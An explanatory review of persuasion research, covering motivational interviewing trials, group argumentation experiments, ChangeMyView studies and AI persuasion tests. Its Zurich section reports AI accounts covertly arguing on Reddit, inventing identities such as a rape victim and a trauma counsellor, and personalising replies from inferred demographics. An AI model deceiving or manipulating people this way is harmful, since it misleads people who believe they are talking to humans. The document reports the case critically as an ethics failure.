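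The links are also weak. The balance of a client's talk accounts for less than 3% of the differences in later behaviour. If the counsellor's technique affected behaviour only by changing that balance, the correlation between technique and behaviour would be about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16, the product of the two links). Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in the session than the theory describes.

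These correlations also don't establish cause. Martin may talk about cutting down because he has already half decided to, in which case he would have cut down whatever he said to the nurse. The empathy result is also hard to interpret because the counsellors were closely supervised in clinical trials and almost all scored well, so there was little variation to relate to the outcomes. The result does agree with Santoro and colleagues' finding that good listening did not make a canvasser's story more persuasive.

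### Trial results by comparison group

*Motivational interviewing* (2005), a meta-analysis of 72 trials, reported a strong short-term effect, averaging 0.77 standard deviations, which fell to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010), one extreme study, with an effect of 3.40, may have inflated the average.

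Lundahl and colleagues included only studies that could isolate the effect of motivational interviewing or compare it directly with something else. Across 132 comparisons from 119 studies, the average effect size was 0.22, and it depended heavily on what the comparison group received.

| Comparison group | Comparisons | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting list or no treatment | 35 | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.42) |
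| Written material | 10 | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.38) |
| Usual treatment, no particular programme | 42 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.31) |
| A specific treatment, such as a twelve-step programme or cognitive behavioural therapy | 39 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Motivational interviewing has a combined effect of 0.28 against the weaker comparison groups. That would move a client from the middle of the comparison group past about 11 more people in every hundred. When the comparison group also gets a specific, structured treatment, the advantage falls by two thirds, to about four people in every hundred, and it may be zero.

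The specific treatments averaged 308 minutes and motivational interviewing 207, although lengths varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Lundahl and colleagues count this in the method's favour because it did about as well in less time, a reasonable view for a clinic choosing what to offer. For understanding persuasion, the more interesting possibility is that very different kinds of counselling work about equally well because of what they share, such as several hours with an attentive professional. Only one study in the collection compared motivational interviewing with attention alone. It favoured motivational interviewing, but the interval, from 0.01 to 0.96, is too wide to settle much.

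Lundahl and colleagues also found a possible sign that responsiveness matters. Against specific treatments, counsellors who followed a written manual had no advantage (0.00), while those without one had an advantage of 0.45. A manual may lead a counsellor to attend to the next step instead of the client. But only 11 comparisons involved counsellors without a manual, and manuals made no difference against the weaker comparison groups. More rigorous studies also found smaller effects against specific treatments, so differences in rigor may explain the gap.

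Lundahl and Burke, the meta-analysis's first and last authors, belong to a network of trainers in the method. They disclosed this and said they had told their team that negative findings were welcome. A later review reached more cautious conclusions. *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (Schwenker and colleagues, 2023) covers 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people and was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the table, positive figures mean less substance use after motivational interviewing, and bold marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

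| Comparison group | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | **0.48** | **0.20** | **0.12** | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment (test results, advice to stop, leaflets) | **−0.14** | 0.07 | **0.12** | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback, without counselling | not measured | 0.09 | **0.24** | **0.24** |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

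The method had no detectable advantage over another active treatment at any point. Its effect compared with no treatment fell to a quarter of its initial size, although different trials measured each period. The assessment and feedback row is the most favourable to the method. People in those control groups received relevant reading material and could ask questions. Cochrane rates the medium-term and long-term advantage over them as moderately certain, but only three trials with 448 people measured the long-term advantage.

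Motivational interviewing is supposed to work by strengthening motivation, but Cochrane found no difference in readiness to change between clients who received it and people who got no treatment (0.05, interval −0.11 to 0.22). Cochrane rates this estimate as very uncertain, and it conflicts with an earlier finding by Lundahl and colleagues of a small gain in intention to change against weak comparison groups.

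A broader overview also suggests small effects and weak studies. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, examined 104 reviews containing 155 usable comparisons. They graded 128 of these as low or very low quality. Eleven comparisons provided moderate-quality evidence of a small benefit, mostly lasting less than six months, for outcomes such as binge drinking and physical activity. Most of the other benefits are unproven because of the low grades, but this doesn't show that the method fails.

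### Interviews about vaccination on maternity wards

Motivational interviewing about vaccination is closer to ordinary persuasion, because the health service chooses the goal before the interview. In Quebec, Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018), in *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*, tested a single interview with mothers on the maternity ward, one or two days after the birth. The year-long study compared 1,140 infants whose mothers had the interview with 1,343 whose mothers did not. The first group had significantly higher vaccination rates in the short term.

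The review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* reports that the comparison group consisted of mothers whom the researchers had screened out or who had not consented. Mothers who turn down a talk about vaccines may well be less willing to vaccinate, so some of the gap may have existed before the interviews. The review counts the matching of the two groups as a strength, but matching may not remove this self-selection.

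In the team's next study, *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (2019), Gagneur, Battista and colleagues measured mothers' hesitancy and intention to vaccinate before and after the interview. Both improved, but there was no control group, so the change could partly reflect mothers giving the answers they thought hospital staff wanted. The team also published a plan for a randomised trial, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec* (2019).

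A French trial, *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, shows how much a control group can matter. It randomly assigned 733 mothers in two hospitals to an interview with a trained midwife or to a leaflet. The interviewed mothers' average score on a 100-point vaccine hesitancy scale fell by a third. After subtracting the change in the leaflet group, the researchers found that the interview reduced the score by 5.8 points. It raised intention to vaccinate by a net 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

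This is one of the few trials to directly compare a conversation with a one-way message on the same subject, and the conversation had the larger effect. The most hesitant mothers changed most, which is encouraging for efforts to persuade opponents. But the interviewed mothers also had a midwife's undivided attention, and they may have wanted to please her when they filled in the questionnaire. The trial measured attitudes and intentions, whereas the weaker Quebec study measured actual vaccinations.

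### Chatbots that deliver the method

Motivational interviewing takes skilled staff and time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025), Ali, Mahmood and colleagues built a counsellor on a large language model and tested it on 106 smokers. In an automated assessment, 98% of its statements fitted the method, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants rated its empathy lower than people typically rate a human counsellor's.

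Before the chat and again a week later, the smokers rated their confidence that they could quit. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether any change came from the method, from chatting about smoking at all, or from signing up for a study about quitting. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of quitting. Lundahl and colleagues found no reliable effect of human motivational interviewing on clients' confidence.

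Controlled trials of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing are rare. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of such systems, includes 15 studies, of which three were randomised. In one, He and colleagues compared an interviewing chatbot for smokers with a neutral chatbot. Because both groups chatted with software, a difference between them would be evidence about the interviewing itself. The other two trials used a confrontational chatbot as the comparison, so if the interviewing version does better, the reason may be that confrontation does harm. The listening experiments with distracted or silent listeners have the same problem. None of the three trials compared a chatbot with a human counsellor or with the same advice as static text.

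More recent work has concentrated on making the software follow the method. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, trained Chinese-language models further on counselling material and assessed whether their replies fitted the principles of motivational interviewing. Imitating a counsellor's technique is useful only to the extent that the technique works, and evidence from human sessions suggests that the technique explains little of the outcome.

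### When the persuader chooses the goal

In motivational interviewing, a nurse encourages a change that the patient already partly wants, whereas a campaigner for a bus tax may be trying to persuade a driver who doesn't want it at all. Practitioners also distinguish the method from persuasion. *Evidence for motivational interviewing in educational settings among medical schools* lists persuasion, along with confrontation and unsolicited advice, among the behaviours that are inconsistent with it.

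A counsellor using motivational interviewing depends on reasons that the client already has. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which describes training counsellors in the method, explains the assumption that people always have some reason to do a thing, even when they aren't motivated to do it. That is plausible for smoking, since smokers have heard the case for quitting many times. But the driver who takes her father to hospital might favour the bus line if she knew it would stop there. Questions about her own reasons won't bring out a fact she doesn't know, so a canvasser would do better to tell her.

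Open questions may work against the campaigner. In Magill and colleagues' data, skilled counsellors heard more sustain talk and more change talk, and sustain talk predicted worse results. A firm opponent has far more objections than doubts, so she could spend an interview rehearsing them. The listening experiments suggest she might then leave with a clearer idea of why she is opposed.

Motivational interviewing can work with people who haven't asked for help. Of the 40 groups in Magill and colleagues' analysis, 30 had not sought treatment, and the link between what clients said and what they later did was about as strong for them as for the others. Some trials included students whose colleges had sent them to counselling for breaking alcohol rules. But students who drink too much suffer the effects themselves and so have some reason to cut down, while a driver whom a campaign asks to pay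 for someone else's bus may have no reason to agree.

Political researchers have only begun to test whether people are persuaded by what they say themselves. In one such experiment, an AI used motivational interviewing. Kalla and Broockman's video experiment found no evidence that getting voters to tell their own stories helps, but its estimates were imprecise, and telling a personal story is not the same as giving a reason for changing one's mind.

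## Arguing together and answering objections

A counsellor using motivational interviewing avoids arguing, and in the immigration experiment canvassers who relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. Argument works far better in small groups discussing a problem with a provable answer. One member who has found the answer can usually convince all the others, whereas a short written argument for the same answer convinces 40 to 50 percent of its readers. Discussion changes less on questions of policy or values, where nobody can prove an answer, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

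### Reasons made for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this contrast with the argumentative theory of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly to let people persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. By reasoning they mean thinking about the reasons for a conclusion, not simply reaching one. Psychologists have mostly assumed instead that people reason to correct their own intuitions and make better decisions.

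They start from the idea that a listener who believes everything is easy to exploit, while one who believes only people she trusts misses much that is true. An argument can avoid both problems. The speaker begins with something the listener already accepts and shows that she can't consistently accept it and reject his conclusion. She can check that step herself, so she doesn't have to trust him.

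If this is what reasoning is for, people should reason differently when they make arguments than when they hear them. A speaker trying to convince someone should look for points on his own side, which would explain confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. A listener who wants to be well informed should try to tell good arguments from bad ones. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber describe the production of reasons as "biased and lazy" and the evaluation of other people's as "much more objective and demanding".

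People reasoned lazily in studies that asked them to defend a view, for example about why children fail at school. Their arguments were shallow and ignored the other side. But the experimenter never challenged them, and Mercier and Sperber think it is sensible to start with an easy argument and work harder only if somebody objects. People who had to debate a topic used better arguments about it afterwards.

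The theory therefore predicts an advantage for dialogue. Suppose each driver in the bus-line town has one of eight equally common objections to the tax, and a leaflet has room to answer two. The leaflet would leave three quarters of the drivers without an answer to their objection. A canvasser who knows all eight answers could hear each driver's objection and answer that one. This advantage depends on the driver stating her real objection and on there being a good answer to it. Researchers have since built a chatbot that applies this idea to objections to genetically modified food.

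### Four cards and one rule

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

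| Card | What on the back would break the rule | Turn it over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | An odd number | Yes |
| K | Nothing, because the rule is only about vowels | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because a consonant may also have an even number | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

The answer is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, the cards the rule mentions, but the 4 can't disprove the rule. Only about one person in ten finds the answer alone.

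David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to students working alone and to groups of five or six. About 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Some of that gain arises because a group is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If each student has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five or six has a 38% to 43% chance of including a solver. The groups did much better than that, so some of them probably worked out the answer together. The study was small, however, and gains in later studies have varied. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups.

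Mercier and Sperber attribute the improvement to people's motive to find flaws in answers they disagree with. Someone who has picked E and 4 on intuition uses reasoning to justify that choice, while someone who prefers another answer will try to prove it wrong. People working alone can also look for evidence against a rule if they dislike it. In another experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, the rule was a stereotype about a group. More than half of the participants to whom an unflattering stereotype applied chose the right cards to disprove it, but fewer than a fifth of the other participants did.

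In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the card puzzle and estimate how well others would do. Both the general public and specialists underestimated how much group discussion helps.

### Better arguments or more confident people

A group might adopt the right answer simply because the member who has it sounds most confident. In an earlier study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of arguments.

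The researchers first removed the influence of confidence by presenting the argument for a puzzle's answer in writing. In the puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it's impossible to tell, because the puzzle doesn't give Linda's marital status. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her.

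Of the 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading another participant's argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer switched about as often as those who were less sure (42% and 36%, a difference well within chance). When Trouche and colleagues altered the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, it persuaded only one person in 26. Readers were evidently responding to the argument's logic.

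Next, Swiss students worked on the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had already solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In four of those groups, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Three of the other 11 groups solved the puzzle even though no member had solved it alone.

Some members of a group that must agree on an answer may merely give in, so the students then worked alone on two new puzzles, one with the same logic and one that looked similar but had a different answer. In the groups that had reached the right answer, 31 of 55 students solved both. Nineteen of the 55 had known the answer from the start, so between 12 and 31 of the 36 who accepted it during the discussion could use what they had learned. Agreement after a discussion can therefore overstate how many people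 were convinced.

### Discussion compared with a one-way explanation

The last experiment by Trouche and colleagues allows a comparison between group discussion and one-way communication. French children aged about ten worked on three arithmetic problems on their own, discussed two of them in groups, and heard an adult explain the third to the class. They then tried new versions of the problems on their own.

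| Problem | Solved alone at first | Solved new version after group discussion | Solved new version after an adult's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widgets | 7% | 23% | 57% |
| Textbook arithmetic | 13% | 39% | 55% |
| Stamp collector | 25% | 39% | 57% |

Discussion helped, but the adult's explanation helped more, probably because in many groups nobody had the right answer to pass on. Children whose groups included someone with the right answer succeeded on the new versions 63%, 56% and 44% of the time, about as often as those who had heard the adult. For these problems, hearing a good argument seems to have mattered more than being able to reply to it. The adult also had a teacher's authority, which a leaflet lacks.

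Claidière, Trouche and Mercier studied larger groups in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), using the Paul and Linda puzzle and another problem with a tempting wrong answer. They divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of about 19. In six groups, students could talk to their neighbours, while in the other six they could only look at their neighbours' answers. Discussion spread the right answer quickly, even in a group where only two of 14 students had it at first. Seeing other people's answers in silence did not speed up improvement. One discussion group in which nobody had the answer scored zero throughout.

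This comparison shows that the difference came from the arguments, since both sets of groups could see what other people thought. It doesn't show that students needed to answer each other's objections, because no group read its neighbours' written reasons without talking. Claidière and colleagues partly addressed this gap with a chain of online participants, each of whom read an argument for the right answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle and wrote one for the next person. The arguments were as persuasive after eight steps as at the beginning.

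The chain favoured the argument more than everyday life would, because the researchers passed on only complete and correct versions. In a follow-up, about half of the people who began with the usual wrong answer switched after reading a complete argument, and 33% switched and could also write out a full argument. At that rate, each person who understood the answer would have to explain it to slightly more than three others for it to keep spreading. However, 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument wrote a complete one.

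A one-way message can persuade people of a counterintuitive answer, though less reliably than a discussion can. Roughly half of the readers accepted the answer, compared with nearly all of the groups. The chance to raise objections may explain this difference, but group members also spent longer on the problem, heard more than one explanation and had to reach agreement. None of these experiments varied responsiveness alone.

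### Questions without a provable answer

The right answer wins because group members accept the same rules of logic or arithmetic and can check each step. It may not win if these conditions are even slightly weaker. In the stamp collector problem, children who had worked out the answer convinced their groups in only eight of 13 cases. In four groups, the children with the right answer were on average less confident than those with a wrong one, and the right answer won in only one of those four.

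Much of what people argue about in public depends on facts they can't check. Mercier, Majima and colleagues observe in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* that people come to believe that vaccines work by deferring to others who are more competent or more confident, or to a majority. Such beliefs are harder to pass on by argument. The researchers let American and Japanese participants see for themselves that an expert was better than they were at a visual task, and most adopted the expert's answer. When these participants tried to pass the answer on, only a minority mentioned the expertise that had convinced them. Other participants, who only read a description of the expert's competence, deferred much less often.

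A mother who trusts her doctor about measles may thus be unable to give her sister a good reason to do the same. Discussion can still help if one participant has relevant knowledge. In the French maternity trial, midwives could answer mothers' worries about vaccines, and their interviews reduced hesitancy more than a leaflet did. The gain looks modest next to the results for logic puzzles, although the scales aren't comparable.

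The claim that people judge arguments carefully is harder to defend on contested questions, where they have opinions to protect. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. The methods were almost identical, but participants rated the study that contradicted their view as much worse. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were producing arguments to protect an opinion they already held and were no longer evaluating the evidence.

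This reply makes the theory harder to test. If careful judgement counts as evaluation and biased judgement as production, hardly any result could contradict the claim that people evaluate well. The reply also makes the theory less encouraging for persuaders. The driver who opposes the bus tax has an opinion to protect, so she may treat the canvasser's case much as Lord's participants treated the unwelcome study. Coppock's experiments give some reason for optimism. People with opposed views usually moved the same way after receiving the same information, so an argument can have some effect even on people who rate it with bias.

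### Groups that already agree

When people who share an opinion discuss it, they often come to hold it more strongly, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Mercier and Sperber argue that this happens because members exchange reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to challenge them, so everyone leaves with additional, untested reasons.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. After the discussions, liberals were more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, and the gap between the cities had widened. The study was small, and because it had no mixed groups, it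 can't show how liberals and conservatives would have influenced each other.

Groups can polarize even when nobody reacts against an argument. If the drivers and bus riders in the bus-line town meet separately to discuss the tax, the drivers will mostly hear arguments against it and the riders will mostly hear arguments for it. Each group moves toward the arguments it hears, as Coppock's findings would predict, so the two end up further apart. A campaign that holds discussion evenings for its supporters may make them more enthusiastic without winning over any opponents.

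Mercier and Sperber regard polarization as a product of artificial settings, such as experiments and committees, where people have to debate even though they agree. They argue that people who agree in everyday life have nothing to debate, but friends who agree about politics do talk about it. When members of a group disagree, discussion often brings them closer together. In a 2016 review, Mercier concludes that more conflict between opinions leads to better outcomes, because people then spend more effort judging arguments than producing them.

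### Other accounts of reasoning, and pressure in groups

Some psychologists accept much of the evidence but doubt the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, allows that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but holds that people then came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. The results of the group experiments would hold even if reasoning had evolved for something else, but Evans's view makes it more plausible that a voter could change her mind by working through a leaflet alone.

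According to a second account, people reason one-sidedly because they can't hold enough in mind at once to consider alternatives. Mercier and Sperber answer that people readily find counterexamples when they dislike a conclusion, even though the task is no easier. They also reject the idea that groups do better simply because people try harder around others, because groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow and paying people rarely improves their reasoning.

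Dominance and conformity are more serious problems for anyone using discussion to persuade. Moshman, whose card experiment supported the case for group reasoning, later pointed out that groups can also be less rational than their members, depending on their size and circumstances. One cause is that members don't always share what they know. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer, but weren't sure of it, tended not to speak up. A voter talking to a canvasser may likewise keep her real objection to herself, so it goes unanswered.

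Conformity seems less of a danger when people can check the reasons for an answer. In their final experiments, Claidière and colleagues told some participants how many of 50 earlier participants had given each answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle. Knowing what the majority thought did not help the right answer spread, and an authoritative source helped only a little. People have much more reason to follow a majority or an authority on questions they can't settle by logic, such as vaccine safety.

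The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion improves performance when people disagree but have common incentives. Students solving a puzzle together have a common incentive because they all want the right answer. A campaigner and a voter disagree but may not share a goal, since he would argue for a bus tax whether or not it was good for her. Unlike the students, she therefore has a reason to be wary, even when his answer to her objection is sound.

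## Argument on Reddit's ChangeMyView

People on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, ask strangers to argue with them, unlike voters whom a campaigner approaches, and they say publicly when a reply has changed their view. In the forum's early years this happened in about 30% of busy discussions. Replies that came early and used words the poster had not used succeeded most often, while long exchanges almost never succeeded. The replies were not randomly assigned, so these patterns are weak evidence about what makes an argument persuasive.

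### How a poster awards a delta

ChangeMyView opened in January 2013. Users post a view they accept may be wrong and explain their reasons in at least 500 characters. Posters must answer replies promptly, and each direct reply must challenge some part of the poster's view. If a reply changes their view, posters answer it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explain how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and ranks members by the number of deltas they have won. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports that the forum had over 3 million members in March 2023.

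If a driver posted her case against a bus-line tax on ChangeMyView, 20 people might each try to change her mind after reading the same reasons, whereas a canvassing trial usually sends one canvasser to each voter. Researchers can therefore compare a reply that worked with one that failed while the person, the question and her stated reasons stay the same. She also marks the successful reply herself, so they don't have to infer from a later survey which argument moved her. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling on the forum, describes the discussions as closely resembling everyday argument on social media. *I understand your perspective* (2026), which examines how language models persuade, uses the forum's archive from before 2016 because it contains no text written by such models.

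### Turns, timing and the number of challengers

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, which contained about 1.26 million comments. To study how exchanges unfold, they kept only discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster.

In discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The advantage of replying early also held for first-time users, so it doesn't arise only because experienced members reply faster. Late challengers may be repeating arguments the poster has already heard.

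Challengers who replied more than once to the poster won deltas more often than those who replied once, but the success rate fell sharply in longer exchanges. It was about one in 3,000 when the challenger replied five times, and none of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies led to a delta.

A challenger usually gets to make a second reply because the poster answered the first, and a poster who answers may already be taking the argument seriously. In that case, the longer exchange reflects her openness rather than causing it. The collapse has a similar explanation. Posters who are convinced early have little left to argue about, so the exchanges that reach a fifth reply are mostly with people who are holding out. These patterns therefore don't establish that a persuader should reply two or three times and then give up. A test of whether more turns persuade would have to vary the number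 of turns at random.

More challengers also meant more changed minds, though each additional one added less. Posters might change their minds because many people disagree with them, or because a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right argument. Tan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at the replies beneath a single opening argument, where people mostly debate the same point. Among threads of equal length, those with one challenger changed the poster's mind more often than those with several. This favours the second explanation and fits the idea that a persuader gains by finding the objection that matters to a particular person. However, Tan and colleagues note that opening arguments that draw in several people may be weaker to begin with.

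### Matched pairs of replies

To study wording, Tan and colleagues matched each successful line of argument with the unsuccessful one in the same discussion whose opening reply was most similar. They measured similarity by shared vocabulary, leaving out common words such as "the". If A and B are the sets of different words in the two replies, then:

**similarity = number of words in both A and B ÷ number of words in either**

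If one reply has 40 distinct words, another has 60, and they share 20, their similarity is the 20 shared words divided by the 80 distinct words in the two replies combined, or 0.25. The method produced 3,456 pairs for building a predictive model and 807 newer pairs for testing it.

In one pair, the poster believed that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply listed several problems, such as who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame. The other described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely enough time to react. The second reply won the delta, and it was also longer, as successful replies usually were.

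The most informative feature was how much a reply's vocabulary differed from the poster's. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post, perhaps because new words bring new information. By contrast, counsellors who use motivational interviewing reflect a client's own words back. Successful replies also contained more links to outside sources and used calmer language.

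The table shows how often a model picked the successful reply from the 807 test pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Text given to the model | Using length alone | Using overlap with the poster's words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening reply | 60% | 65% |
| All the challenger's replies in the exchange | 66% | about 71% |
| Opening replies, cut to equal length | 50% | about 64% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that wording itself matters, because length can't help the model there. Even so, the model was wrong about one pair in three. Order of entry predicted which of two similar replies would win with only 54.3% accuracy on the pairs used to build the model.

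Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change her mind. Human readers asked which of two posters was more likely to change her mind did no better than chance. A model trained on 10,743 posts and tested on 1,529 scored 0.54 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, meaning that it would rank a poster who changed her mind above one who did not about 54 times in 100. Signals this weak would be of very little use to a canvasser. Posters who changed their minds wrote "I" more often and "we" less often, and they used calmer and more positive words. They were also more likely to write "help" and "please" and less likely to write "nothing" and "certain."

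Practice did not appear to help the challengers either. People who made more attempts had higher success rates, but among those with at least 16 attempts, the rate did not rise over time. Frequent challengers may have been better from the start, or they may have improved but taken on harder cases.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) looked at posts on social, ethical, moral and political questions and linked deltas to the values people express. This is compatible with the finding on vocabulary, since a reply can appeal to something the poster cares about while telling her something new. But the newer study reuses the archive that Tan and colleagues released, as do *ARGUS* and *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion and polarization. The forum had about 211,000 subscribers when Tan and colleagues wrote and 3.8 million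 by 2025. More analyses of the same old discussions can't show whether the patterns still hold in the larger forum.

### What a delta can show

Tan and colleagues do not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings, and the forum limits what anyone could claim. Its posters have volunteered to be challenged, unlike people approached on their doorsteps, so the 30% rate is little evidence of how often a canvasser would succeed. There is also no control group, so a stranger's reply could get the credit for a change that was already under way, for example if a neighbour had made the poster doubt her view before she posted.

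A delta is also a public gesture in a community that expects people to be open-minded, so some are probably awarded out of politeness. The threshold can also be low: in a discussion about paying some teachers more than others, one poster awarded a delta with thanks for raising factors he had ignored, which is different from giving up his view. But *Change My View?* argues that deltas almost certainly understate smaller shifts, because a delta is all or nothing and the poster alone decides whether to award it.

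ChangeMyView does not record what posters think a month later, so the opinion changes that posters mark with deltas may fade as quickly as those Coppock measured after one-way messages.

The archive is also hard to use for comparing dialogue with one-way messages, because it contains no untailored messages. Even a challenger's opening reply responds to the poster's written reasons, so it is more responsive than a leaflet. Only controlled experiments can supply untailored messages for comparison.

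### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue on the forum without telling its members. According to their unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The "community aligned" replies came from a model that the researchers had further trained on comments that had won deltas.

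The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Personalized | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Generic | 17% (12 to 23) |
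| Community aligned | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human members' direct replies | 3% (2 to 3) |

According to the abstract, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The random assignment supports comparisons among the first three rows. Knowing personal details about the poster added almost nothing, and training on successful comments seems to have made the replies worse. The comparison with people is much weaker because the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless and late ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 and arrived early. The researchers report that the AI's advantage remained after they adjusted for timing, but that doesn't remove the difference in selection.

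The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the delta rates are too high. It is also unclear whether the AI changed any minds that would otherwise have stayed the same. A quick reply may win a delta that would have gone to a person who made the same point an hour later. To check this, the researchers would have needed a randomly chosen set of posts with no AI reply.

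Some of the persuasion may have come from lies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments the moderators later released. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience as a source of authority. Stories from members of a group persuaded voters in the canvassing trials, so invented stories may well have worked here too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the arguments.

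The released comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts hardly ever returned to answer a poster. If the archive is complete, the delta rates describe single replies written for one person, with almost no dialogue.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the members on 26 April. The forum bans bots and requires people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members instead of observing them, and had not asked first. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum might stop arguing in good faith if they suspect they are talking to bots.

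The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that posters on the forum ask for counterarguments, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, but then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Retraction Watch learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

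Only a short abstract of the study remains. No journal has reviewed it, and other researchers can't check the data. It is reasonable evidence that AI replies won deltas from people who believed they were talking to a human, but poor evidence that AI is several times as persuasive as people. It also doesn't show that covert AI can sway people who haven't asked for an argument. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly against its users' views for eight weeks shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

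### OpenAI's persuasion test

OpenAI (2024) had its models write replies to existing posts from the forum but did not post them there. Human raters scored how persuasive these replies were, along with replies that members had written. OpenAI published the results in the safety report for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, meaning the chance that raters find a model's reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human's. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between about 80 and 90. OpenAI reserves the term "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95, and none of these models scored that high.

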